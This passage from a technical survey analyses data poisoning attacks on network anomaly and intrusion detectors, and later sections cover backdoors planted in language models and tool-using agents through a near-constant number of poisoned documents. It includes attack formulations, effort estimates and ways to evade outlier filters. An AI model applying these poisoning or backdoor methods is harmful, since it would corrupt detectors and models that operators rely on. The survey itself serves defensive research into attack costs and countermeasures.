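Suppose a detector watches two independent measurements, with variances of 9 and 1, and keeps only the direction of greatest variance. This is the direction of the first measurement, so all of a flood on the second counts as residual. The attacker then adds chaff to the second measurement that rises and falls with the first, but by half as much. This increases the second variance to 3.25 and turns the direction of greatest variance 29 degrees towards the second measurement. Only 88% of a flood there now counts as residual, so if the threshold is unchanged, the attacker can send a flood 14% larger without setting off an alarm.

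Random chaff with the same variance would not turn the direction, because the variance of the second measurement would be 3.25, still below the first's 9. If random chaff pushed the second variance above 9, the direction would align with the second measurement and the detector would miss floods there.

Honest points pull a centroid back, but they cannot cancel the variance that an attacker adds to a subspace detector's data. They hinder the attack only because the detector keeps a limited number of directions, so the attacker's flow must be large enough relative to the largest honest flows to influence which directions are kept.

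Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, compared three attackers with different knowledge of the network.

- **The uninformed attacker** knows nothing about current traffic and switches chaff on and off at random.
- **The locally informed attacker** sees the traffic on the link where the chaff enters. This attacker adds chaff only when that traffic is above average, and adds more the farther above average it is.
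- **The globally informed attacker** knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere.

No real attacker could know as much as the third one, which the researchers included to find the limits of the method. Even with that knowledge, the best plan they found put all the chaff on the flow that the attacker would later flood. Knowing about the rest of the network only helped the attacker decide when to send the chaff.

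### One week of poisoning

The researchers trained the detector on a poisoned week of Abilene traffic and tested it on the following week. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each five-minute interval and recorded how many floods the detector missed. They poisoned one flow at a time and averaged the results.

| Average extra traffic on the flow's links | Attacker | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
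| None | – | 3.67% |
| 10% | Locally informed | 28% |
| 10% | Globally informed | 38% |
| 30% | Globally informed | About 90% |

An earlier summary of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gave slightly lower figures. It reported that the locally informed attacker raised the rate of missed floods from 4% to 8% by adding 4% more traffic, and to 24% by adding 10% more. It also found that keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector.

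The attacker here adds traffic rather than training points, so none of these percentages is an injection effort. Chaff changes existing measurements, and the training set contains 2,016 points a week whatever the attacker does. On a busy backbone link, 10% more traffic can be a great deal. Honest traffic was present throughout, however, which makes the test more realistic in that respect than experiments in which the attacker supplies all the new data.

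The outcome is also a rate averaged over widely differing flows instead of a yes or no for one target. Even without poisoning, the detector was very poor at noticing floods on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, while floods on most other flows left large residuals. An attacker interested in one flow would need the rate for that flow. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker with a 28% chance can try again, but each failed attempt sets off an alarm.

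Poisoning reduced both true and false alarms, so the operator would see fewer alarms overall. When the locally informed attacker added 20% extra traffic, the detector was close to random guessing at every threshold.

### Gradual poisoning

The detector retrains every week, so an attacker can start with a little chaff and send more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues named this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. Before each retraining, they removed everything that the current detector had flagged, so only chaff that it had missed entered the training data.

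In the tests, average traffic on the poisoned links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks, the detector missed 50% of floods at 5% growth and more than 70% at 15%. The admission rule did little to stop this. At the three slower rates, it rejected about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but after a month the poisoned detector rejected no more than in the slower attacks.

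A one-week attack needed about 18% more traffic to make the detector miss half the floods. In a gradual attack, weekly growth of 5% compounds, so by the third week the links carry about 16% more traffic than before the attack, which is nearly as much. The main advantage of the gradual attack is that traffic never rises by more than 5% from one week to the next, which an operator might mistake for ordinary growth.

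The comparison is only approximate because the gradual tests used artificial traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of Abilene data, but it changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attack. They therefore generated weeks of stable traffic from a model fitted to one real week. They argued that stable traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so failure there is strong evidence against it. This is a reasonable criticism of the method, but the tests did not measure how fast the attack would work during natural drift. They also proposed ANTIDOTE, a more robust replacement for the detector.

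### Support vectors and reserve points

A subspace detector uses every training point to calculate its directions, while a support vector machine does not use most of them once it is trained. The ordinary support vector machine, which learns from two labelled classes, places its boundary to make the gap between the classes as wide as possible, with a penalty for points on the wrong side. Each training point then belongs to one of three groups.

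- **Reserve points** lie well inside their own class. They have zero weight, and removing one would leave the boundary where it is.
- **Margin support vectors** lie exactly on the edge of the gap and hold it in position.
- **Error support vectors** lie inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary, and have the largest weight that the machine allows.

As in the Air Force tests on colours, an injected point has no effect unless it becomes a support vector. The limit on weights also restricts how far any single point can move the boundary.

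Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to find a harmful position for an injected point. The problem has two levels, because the attacker chooses a point and the machine then chooses its boundary in response. Researchers call this a bilevel optimisation problem. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes it as the usual way to formulate poisoning. In this case, the attacker looks for the point x that maximises

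L(x) = max(0, 1 − y₁fₓ(v₁)) + … + max(0, 1 − yₘfₓ(vₘ))

where fₓ is the score given by a machine trained on the clean data and x together. The points v₁ to vₘ form a separate validation set, and the labels y₁ to yₘ are +1 or −1. A validation point adds to L if it is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The outer level of the problem is the choice of x, and the inner level is the training hidden inside fₓ.

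Biggio and colleagues choose x by starting from a point in one class, giving it the other class's label and moving it in small steps, each in the direction that increases L fastest. They can calculate this direction without retraining the machine to test each possible one, because a trained machine satisfies a set of balance conditions that determine how the weights must change when x moves slightly. For instance, every margin support vector has to stay exactly on the edge of the gap.

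The calculation holds only while no training point changes group, so the steps have to be small. The search can also get stuck if x becomes a reserve point, because moving it slightly then has no effect on the boundary and the calculation gives no direction to follow. Even a successful search may find only a local maximum of L, which can have many.

The attacker searches in the original feature space, which avoids the difficulty that Kloft and Laskov met with kernels. In intrusion detection, though, the attacker would still have to find traffic with the required features.

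### One bad digit in a hundred

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines, each trained on 100 images of handwritten digits to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the examples they present, one injected image raised the error rate on new images from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack altered the image to look more like the digit it was labelled as. For example, it straightened the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 until it resembled a 1.

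Adding a randomly chosen image with the wrong label did much less damage, so the position of the injected point mattered as well as its label. The error rate rose steadily with more injected points, but results varied widely between runs, probably because the training sets were small.

The error rate measures general damage. A rate of 20% means that the machine misclassifies one image in five, but not necessarily the image the attacker cares about. *Wild Patterns* draws the same distinction between attacks that cause errors of any kind and attacks that cause specific ones. To cause a specific error, the attacker only needs to change the outer objective, replacing the loss over the whole validation set with one that measures how far the target is from the desired classification.

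### Targeting one anomaly in a one-class machine

Bhargava (2019) made that change for the one-class support vector machine in the dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*. The new objective is the squared difference between the target's score and the score at which the detector would accept it. The search starts with an injected point at the target, moves that point step by step, and adds more points until the detector accepts the target.

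Bhargava drew 700 normal records from each of several datasets and used ten anomalies of each kind as targets. The table shows the results for network intrusions with a Gaussian kernel as the similarity function. Back, Neptune, Teardrop and Hulk are denial-of-service attacks, while ipsweep and nmap scan a network for machines and services. Hulk comes from the traffic dataset CICIDS2017, and the others come from the much older KDD Cup '99. The last two columns show Bhargava's results with an earlier attack that maximises general loss.

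| Intrusion | Targeted attack: average points | General attack: average points | General attack: targets accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 2.7 | 6.4 | 50% |
| Neptune | 3.1 | 10.5 | 90% |
| Teardrop | 3.7 | 6.8 | 60% |
| ipsweep | 4.2 | 6.25 | 40% |
| nmap | 4.9 | 3 | 10% |
| Hulk | 5.9 | 1 | 10% |

The targeted attack succeeded every time, using fewer than six poisoned points on average, or less than 0.9% of the training set. The general attack needed more points against most of these intrusions and often failed. It averaged fewer points than the targeted attack in two cases, but only one target in ten got past the detector in those cases. How well a detector resists general damage is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists an attack on one target.

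The number of poisoned points needed also depended on the kernel. The targeted attack took an average of 3.4 points with a linear kernel, 4 with a Gaussian kernel and 8.74 with a polynomial kernel. Each average covers all the datasets that Bhargava could test with that kernel, including some unrelated to networks. The datasets differ between kernels because the detector accepted some of the anomalies before any attack when it used a linear or polynomial kernel.

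### Predicting the number of points

Bhargava wanted an estimate that a defender could calculate without knowing which intrusion to expect. The estimate starts from the setting C, the largest fraction of training points that the machine may leave outside its boundary. If an attacker injects points that are more abnormal than the target, those points use up this allowance. The machine then has to move its boundary outwards, and eventually the target falls inside it.

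With n training points, the allowance is about Cn points, so the attacker should never need more than that. Some honest points may already be more abnormal than the target, and these also use up the allowance. Bhargava assumed that the distances of training points from the boundary follow a bell curve. If the target lies c standard deviations from the middle of that curve, the expected effort is

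n × [C − P(c < Z < 6)]

where P(c < Z < 6) is the proportion of a bell curve between c and 6 standard deviations above its middle. With 700 training points and C = 2%, the allowance is 14 points. The formula gives these estimates:

| Target's distance (standard deviations) | Honest points farther out | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 14.0 |

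The number of poisoned points needed to force a misclassification rises quickly just outside the boundary and then levels off at Cn, whereas for a centroid detector that keeps all its data, the number grows exponentially with distance.

The formula also implies that an operator can force an attacker to inject more points by increasing C, and Bhargava's tests showed this pattern. But C is roughly the share of normal training data that the machine flags, so doubling the number of points needed in this way would about double the false alarms.

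### How well the estimate matched

To test the estimate, Bhargava simulated a second attacker with limited knowledge, who follows the reasoning above and adds points more abnormal than the target. This attack needed an average of 6.3 points with the Gaussian kernel, 9.4 with the polynomial and 9.94 with the linear. Across the three kernels, the added points averaged 1.22% of the training set, compared with 0.76% for the attack that optimises each point.

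Bhargava judged the estimates comparable to these counts, but presented the comparison in charts and did not give a number for the typical error. The averages are at least consistent with the upper limit. For the Gaussian kernel, C was 1% or 2%, which gives limits of 7 and 14 points, and the average of 6.3 is below both.

Individual targets fit the limits less well. Getting every anomaly of a given kind accepted took an average of 1.14% of the training set, but the most difficult case took 4.2%, or about 29 points, which is more than twice the higher limit. Either the search missed an attack that needed fewer points, or the reasoning behind the limit failed. That reasoning assumes that the injected points remain more abnormal than the target after retraining, but a Gaussian kernel can stretch the boundary around them and leave the target outside.

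More importantly, neither attack has to satisfy an admission rule. The limited-knowledge attack requires points that the current detector flags, so an operator who retrains only on traffic the detector classifies as normal would reject them all. Bhargava's counts therefore apply under the looser contamination assumption. McPAD resisted every attack in the Air Force tests, so the low counts do not apply to every detector built from one-class machines.

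The false-alarm limit that Kloft and Laskov proposed for centroid detectors would probably not help either, because the boundary in Bhargava's tests mostly expanded and false alarms usually became slightly rarer. For Neptune, with the Gaussian kernel, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. But for CICIDS2017, the published rate rose from 1% to 5%, which Bhargava does not explain.

Bhargava also attacked the local outlier factor, a detector that flags a point if its surroundings are much emptier than those of its neighbours. With the number of neighbours set to 20, an attacker could always succeed by placing 20 points around the target. The attacks took 7.6 points on average. This upper limit depends on the number of neighbours the detector considers, not on the size of the training set.

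### Who supplies the labels

One-class and subspace detectors treat all their training data as normal. A supervised classifier learns from traffic labelled as normal or as an intrusion, so the effect of an injected point depends on its label as well as its position. The points an attacker can inject therefore depend on who assigns the labels.

An attacker has the most freedom when the labels come with the data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) describes several ways this could happen. An attacker might upload a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, set up a false copy of a trusted dataset, or infiltrate or bribe a data-labelling company. Such an attacker can inject copies of the target itself, labelled as normal, and so has little need to work out how to place points near the boundary.

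If the operator's own experts assign correct labels, the attacker can add normal examples only by sending harmless traffic, but that traffic can still help a later attack. In experiments on the email filter SpamBayes, Berkeley researchers considered messages with innocent text but with headers typical of the spam that the attacker would send later. Recipients might reasonably file these messages as legitimate, and the filter would then learn to associate the headers with legitimate mail. By controlling less than 10% of the training data, the attacker got almost 90% of the later spam into the inbox. An intruder might try something similar with harmless connections that share some features with a planned intrusion, but the email result does not show how many connections that would take.

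A detector that labels its own training data falls between these cases. The attacker cannot choose a label but can predict it from the current boundary, which makes a gradual attack possible.

In federated learning, several organisations train copies of one model on their own data and send only the updates to a central server, which combines them. The server never sees the traffic or its labels, so an attacker who controls one participant can choose the data, the labels and possibly the update itself. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* cites several defences that look for unusual updates from participants. It makes more sense to count the participants an attacker must control than the poisoned records, since one participant could submit a harmful update without training on any records.

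### Accuracy losses are not attack costs

Many studies of detectors trained on labelled data measure how much performance falls as the share of poisoned data grows. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for networks of connected devices. It retrains a random forest, a gradient boosting model, logistic regression and a deep neural network on poisoned data, then compares each with the same type of model trained on clean data. This shows which models lose the most accuracy under a given attack, but not how many poisoned points an attacker would need to get one chosen intrusion accepted.

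The same applies to most label-flipping experiments, in which the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not their features. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* explains that label flipping is meant to degrade performance openly, so ordinary performance figures are the right way to measure its effect.

A model that loses ten percentage points of accuracy may still flag a chosen target, because its new errors are on other inputs. In Bhargava's comparison, the attack designed to cause general loss failed on nine of the ten nmap targets.

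There is less evidence of any kind for industrial plants. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that poisoning of these detectors has received much less direct study than evasion. Earlier work concentrated on detectors that keep learning while in use, so it did not fully cover contamination of the normal data used in initial development. Little published evidence is therefore available on how much contamination a new detector would tolerate in recordings of a plant's normal operation.

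### Backdoors in neural network detectors

A neural network has far more adjustable weights than a support vector machine, and no small group of training points determines its boundary. To find the best point to inject, the attacker would have to calculate how changing that point affects the whole course of training. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes work that made this calculation efficient enough for neural networks, and methods that also keep the poisoned points from looking like outliers. According to *Wild Patterns*, efficiency matters because the attacker has to retrain the model repeatedly as the points change.

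Backdoors spare the attacker much of this work, because the attacker can use an unusual feature value as the trigger and the neural network learns it during training. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* tested how few poisoned records this takes. The experiments used a neural network with five hidden layers and the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, which has more than 80 features for each network flow. The attacker wanted the neural network to classify later botnet traffic, password guessing and two forms of denial of service as benign.

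Poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in every million, was enough to create an effective backdoor, and performance on clean data stayed about the same. The most effective triggers were timing features, such as the total time between packets sent in reply. Triggers based on packets per second required much more poisoning.

Ten poisoned training points in a million is far below the percentages for centroid detectors, hidden Markov models or one-class support vector machines, but the figure applies only to intrusions that carry the trigger. The number of poisoned points needed for an unaltered intrusion is unknown.

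The attacker must alter the intrusion to use the backdoor, but plain evasion also alters the intrusion and requires no poisoning. The same experiments provide some evidence on how the two compare. To find hidden triggers, the researchers changed one feature at a time and recorded the smallest change that made the network classify at least 80% of intrusions as benign. In a model with a backdoor in the rate of reply packets, that feature ranked only 21st in sensitivity, with a change of 4.0 on a normalised scale. The most sensitive feature, the variation in time between outgoing packets, needed a change of 0.48 and was unrelated to the backdoor. Clean models often had such weaknesses too.

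These changes were to feature values, and a real intruder could not adjust one timing feature without affecting others. Even so, an attacker who can reshape an intrusion may not need a backdoor in this network. The rate of ten flows per million therefore describes how easily the network learns a trigger, not the least effort needed to get an intrusion past the detector.

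## Whether a larger training set makes poisoning harder

For detectors that average their training data, an attacker must inject more poisoned points when the training set is larger, to offset the additional honest examples, but those points do not have to make up a larger percentage of the data. Backdoors in language models are worse for the defender, since about the same number of poisoned documents has worked on models trained on very different amounts of text.

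### What averaging implies

One injected point's influence on a mean falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the training set size. The number of injected points needed, n(eᴰ − 1) in the earlier centroid formula, therefore grows in proportion to n. For a target at D = 0.1, the formula gives about 105 injected points with 1,000 training points, 1,052 with 10,000 and 10,517 with 100,000, or about 10.5% of the original training set each time.

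With a larger training set, the detector estimates the mean and radius more accurately, but the target is no farther from normal traffic, so D stays the same. BAE Systems found the same pattern in detectors that do not use a simple mean, such as HMMPayl.

With some detectors, a larger training set does not even raise the number of poisoned points an attacker needs. In the Purdue experiments, 20 injected points were always enough to force a misclassification by the local outlier factor, and adding a million honest records far from the target would not raise that limit.

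### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A better learning algorithm might tolerate a larger percentage of poisoned examples than a mean does. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify a given target correctly, no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/m poisoned ones. The conjecture leaves the constant factor open, so N/m gives only the order of magnitude.

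Suppose that 100 clean examples are enough to learn that an intrusion is malicious, and the operator has 10,000 examples. The operator could divide them into 100 groups, each large enough to give the right answer alone. But 100 poisoned examples are enough to put one in every group, so the operator can no longer count on any group being clean. With 100,000 examples, it takes about 1,000 poisoned ones to reach every group, which is still 1%. If the intrusion is harder to recognise and takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, those 100,000 examples make only 100 groups, and about 100 poisoned examples, or 0.1%, are enough.

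On this view, collecting more data raises the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate, but the percentage it can tolerate rises only if it needs fewer examples to learn. Wang and colleagues pointed out that voting among models trained on separate parts of the data would come within a constant factor of the limit on tolerable poisoning.

The conjecture, like injection effort, concerns one target at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) cautions against extending it to overall accuracy by averaging over targets, because a single set of poisoned examples would then have to work on every target at once. The conjecture also assumes a stronger attacker than the Air Force experiments do, one who can remove honest examples as well as add poisoned ones.

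### What has been proved

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for two simple tasks. In the easier one, the examples fall into k perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label goes with which group. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats any learner. In the harder one, knowing one input's label doesn't help predict any other input's label, so the learner has to memorise them all. With 1,000 possible inputs, this takes on the order of 1,000 examples, and poisoning about a thousandth of the data is enough to defeat any learner.

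A more general argument, similar to Kearns and Li's, starts with two possible networks. The target is normal on one and an intrusion on the other, and their traffic differs in only 1% of examples. A learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to tell the networks apart, because a much smaller sample will probably contain none that differ. An attacker who alters 1% of the training data can make one network's traffic look exactly like the other's.

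This argument gives only a minimum for m, and m can be much larger if labels are noisy. Suppose that identical records are benign 51% of the time and malicious 49%. A majority vote among 2,500 of them finds the more common label about 84% of the time. If that accuracy is good enough, m is 2,500, and with a million records N/m is 400. But an attacker would have to relabel about 10,000 records to produce a tie. The gap between these two numbers widens as the labels get closer to even, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture is a better guide when each input has one clear label.

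*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for an attacker who knows the target and can replace a fraction η of the training set. If some rule available to the learner is always correct, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is on the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the available rules are. For flat boundaries with ten features, d is 11, so corrupting 0.1% of the data can cause an error of around 1%, up to a constant factor.

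That limit does not depend on the size of the training set. As the set grows, a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller fraction of it, so a suitable learner should eventually be able to ignore them. The protection improves more slowly if no available rule is always correct. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that the extra error can then be on the order of √(dη), so cutting it to a tenth requires reducing the poisoned fraction a hundredfold.

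### About 250 documents in language models

These theorems describe the best possible learner, and ordinary training can do much worse. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly into each training set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

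The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

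The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In one test, the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Under a formula fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data adds only about five poisoned examples to the number needed, although the researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example changes the model, had a larger effect, raising the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

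### Later tests of the constant count

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors in models that operate software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Attacks often succeeded with about 1,000 or more, and adding clean data did not prevent this. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much narrower range than in the earlier study.

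Later training may also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their backdoor, and that 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced its effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after several later stages of training, at poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%. Even the lower rate is three times the share of poisoned data that worked on Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model before any such training.

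Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The classifier then classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7s when the patch was added to them. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised that figure to 60.5%.

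Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean images keep the classifier from attributing the label 7 to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, because only the patch can then explain the label. The effect requires clean examples similar to the poisoned ones, and in a related experiment on language models it also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. More clean traffic of the same kind as a poisoned record might therefore make a backdoor in an intrusion detector more effective, though nobody appears to have tested this.

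### Why a trigger differs from an existing target

The number of false records an attacker needs can grow with the training set or stay the same, depending on the attack. Suppose a detector counts, for each value of some feature, how many training records experts have labelled benign and how many malicious, and follows the majority. If a certain value occurs in 1% of the honest records, always in intrusions, an attacker who wants the detector to accept it needs more than 100 false records labelled benign in a training set of 10,000, and more than 10,000 in a set of a million. If the attacker instead chooses a value that never occurs in honest traffic, one such record is enough at either size.

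Clean examples do not contain a rare trigger, so adding more of them provides no evidence against the association the attacker wants. In practice, a neural network needs more than one poisoned example to learn that association, because each example changes its weights only slightly and later training can erase the change.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of the training data is poisoned and the model has to separate the trigger from ordinary variation in the data. The required strength grows as 1/√π for a linear model, but only as the fourth root of 1/π for a model that can learn a new feature to recognise the trigger. If the clean data grows twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the trigger must be about 4.5 times as strong in the linear model and 2.1 times as strong in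 the other. The slower growth does not fully explain why a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough in the language-model experiments, because those experiments did not strengthen the trigger as the data grew.

The percentage still matters when poisoned examples compete with honest ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests attempts to change a language model's preference between two things without a trigger. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens increased the intended preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. General damage also depends on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the rise in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law in that share.

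An intrusion the attacker leaves unchanged may fall between these cases. Anomaly detectors flag it because little honest traffic resembles it, so few honest examples directly counteract the poisoned ones. Honest data far from the target still hinders an attack on a centroid detector but not one on the local outlier factor, so the protection from a larger training set also depends on how the detector uses that data.

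The 250-document figure applies only to inputs that carry the trigger, so it is not an estimate of how many points an attacker must inject against an intrusion detector. Still, the result is a reason for operators of neural network detectors not to assume that a larger dataset will dilute a backdoor. In the backdoor experiments on network flows, ten poisoned flows per million were enough, but that rate does not predict how many a dataset ten times larger would need. Testing this would require adding clean data while holding the number of poisoned flows fixed.

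### More traffic and more time

An operator can enlarge a training set by monitoring a busier network or by collecting data for longer. Suppose a site receives 14,500 honest requests a day and an attacker adds 1,000, or 6.5% of the traffic. If the site were ten times busier, the attacker's share would fall to 0.7%. Collecting for ten weeks instead of one also gives the operator ten times as much data, but the attacker can then send 70,000 requests instead of 7,000, so the share stays at 6.5%, above the critical share of 5.5% calculated earlier for the nearest web exploit.

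Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that the number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when extra examples are easy to add. They propose measuring how long before the end of data collection the attack began and how long it lasted. An attacker can send more requests but cannot backdate them if the operator records arrival times reliably.

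Clean data from before the attack can therefore provide protection that the attacker cannot match just by continuing to send data at the same rate. Consider a centroid detector that keeps all its data, with the traffic figures above and the nearest exploit as the target. If the operator had one week of clean traffic when the attack began, the expected displacement would reach the target after about 40 days. With a year of clean traffic, it would take nearly six years. To keep that protection, however, the operator must continue training on old traffic, which may no longer describe the network.

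## Defences and how far they raise the attack cost

An operator who lacks years of clean traffic can still screen new training data, choose a learner that is less sensitive to extreme points, make retraining harder to predict or combine several models. A useful defence forces the attacker to inject more points or control a larger share of the traffic, without reducing accuracy, increasing false alarms or slowing adaptation too much. Researchers have rarely measured defences this way, but the formulas for the centroid detector give estimates for several defences.

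### Rejecting points that hurt performance

The "reject on negative impact" defence, or RONI, tests each new point before admitting it to the training set. The operator trains the detector with and without the point, then compares the two versions on a trusted set of labelled examples. If the point increases the number of errors, the operator discards it. BAE Systems listed RONI as a subject for future research.

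Viegas, Santin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecção de Intrusão Através de Aprendizagem de Fluxo no Ambiente do Adversário*, note that such a check worked well on a spam filter, but only because the researchers had labels for every message. On a live network nobody labels the traffic in advance. An operator could label a small set by hand but would have to keep it up to date, because with an old set the first records from a new, legitimate service might appear to do harm.

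The check also detects general damage better than an attack on one target. In a centroid detector with 1,000 training points, one injected point moves the centre by about a thousandth of the radius, which will seldom change how the detector classifies any of the few hundred examples used in the check. Those examples don't include the target unless the operator has guessed what the attacker wants. Poisoning can even improve the results. In Bhargava's attacks on one-class support vector machines, false alarms usually fell slightly, so a check that used only normal traffic would probably have accepted the injected points as a group.

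RONI needs an extra round of training for every candidate. At the site where Kloft and Laskov recorded their web requests, that would be about 14,500 rounds a day.

### Removing outliers

Outlier removal discards training points that look unusual, and it needs no trusted examples. A mild form admits only points that the detector classifies as normal. An operator could be stricter and admit only points well inside the boundary, which would limit how far each injected point can pull the centre.

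For the Air Force colour data, with 1,000 training colours, green-yellow as the target and a radius that flags 0.1% of normal colours, the centroid formula gives an injection effort of about 355 points. If the operator retrained only on points within half the radius, each injected point would move the centre half as far, and the effort would rise to about 837. But the detector would stop learning from about 25% of honest colours. This loss grows quickly with the number of features, because in many dimensions nearly all points lie far from their mean. For bell-shaped data with 100 features, a limit of half the radius would exclude practically every honest point.

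Those counts, in which the stricter filter more than doubles the injection effort, assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. When honest traffic also arrives, the stricter filter makes the attack easier, because it discards the honest points on the far side that would have pulled the centre back. For a fixed window of colours, the critical share falls from about 23% to about 16%.

### Attacks designed to pass outlier filters

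The calculation above assumes an attacker who knows about the filter. Many tests of filters have not. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, compared the two situations on linear support vector machines. The attacker added poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training set. The defender then removed the most unusual 5% of each class, which is more than the attacker had added. Five filters measured how unusual a point was in different ways:

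- its distance from the mean of its class;
- its distance from that mean along the line joining the two class means;
- how badly a model trained on all the data, poison included, fits it;
- how much of it lies outside the main directions of variation, as in a subspace detector;
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, but not three new ones designed to evade them. On the Enron emails, about 124 injected messages raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, 750 injected reviews raised the error rate from 12% to 29%.

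The new attacks put their points close together, which weakens the last three filters. The neighbour filter can catch a single odd point because it is far from everything else, but six odd points in the same place have five close neighbours each. In the filter based on a trained model, fitting one point in a cluster means fitting them all, so training is more likely to fit that region, and the points then no longer stand out. The remaining filter uses the main directions of variation in the data, and a cluster can turn one of these towards itself. All three filters learn what is normal from data that already contain the poison, and a cluster influences what they learn more than scattered points do.

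Clustering the poisoned points need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved this for two-class support vector machines when a fixed filter accepts a convex region for each class (one without dents or holes). In that case, an attacker who puts all the poisoned points for each class at one location can produce any model that scattered points could, with the same number of points or fewer. Removing duplicates does not help much, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly. On Enron, a simpler attack that did not cluster its points never raised the error rate above 11% under the model-based and subspace filters.

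The two filters based on class means resist clusters of poisoned points better, because 3% of the data cannot move a mean far when the filter excludes distant points. To get poisoned points past these filters, the researchers searched only positions that the filter would accept.

The attacker knew the clean training data, the learning method and the test messages. Without the test messages, the least weakened attack still raised the error rate on Enron to 19.0%, compared with 23.7% when the attacker had them. The attacks did less damage on two image datasets, so the weakness of the filters depends partly on the data.

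Koh and colleagues measured general error rates, not injection effort, but their results mean that measuring injection effort with an attack that ignores the filter can greatly overstate the filter's protection.

### Robust estimation in place of filtering

Robust estimation leaves suspicious points in the training set but limits their influence. Rubinstein and colleagues used it in ANTIDOTE, which replaces the subspace detector that chaff can mislead. Viegas and colleagues summarise ANTIDOTE as robust principal component analysis combined with a threshold based on the Laplace distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability than a normal distribution does.

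The ordinary method chooses its directions by variance, which squares each reading's deviation from the mean, so a few large readings can dominate it. A robust version can instead use the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their median.

In the earlier example, two independent measurements have variances of 9 and 1. If the attacker adds 10 units to the second measurement in a random tenth of the intervals, its variance rises from 1 to 10, so the ordinary method picks the second measurement as its main direction and misses floods there. The median absolute deviation of the second measurement rises only from 0.67 to 0.77, while that of the first is 2.02. The robust direction therefore stays close to the first measurement, and most of a flood on the second still counts as residual.

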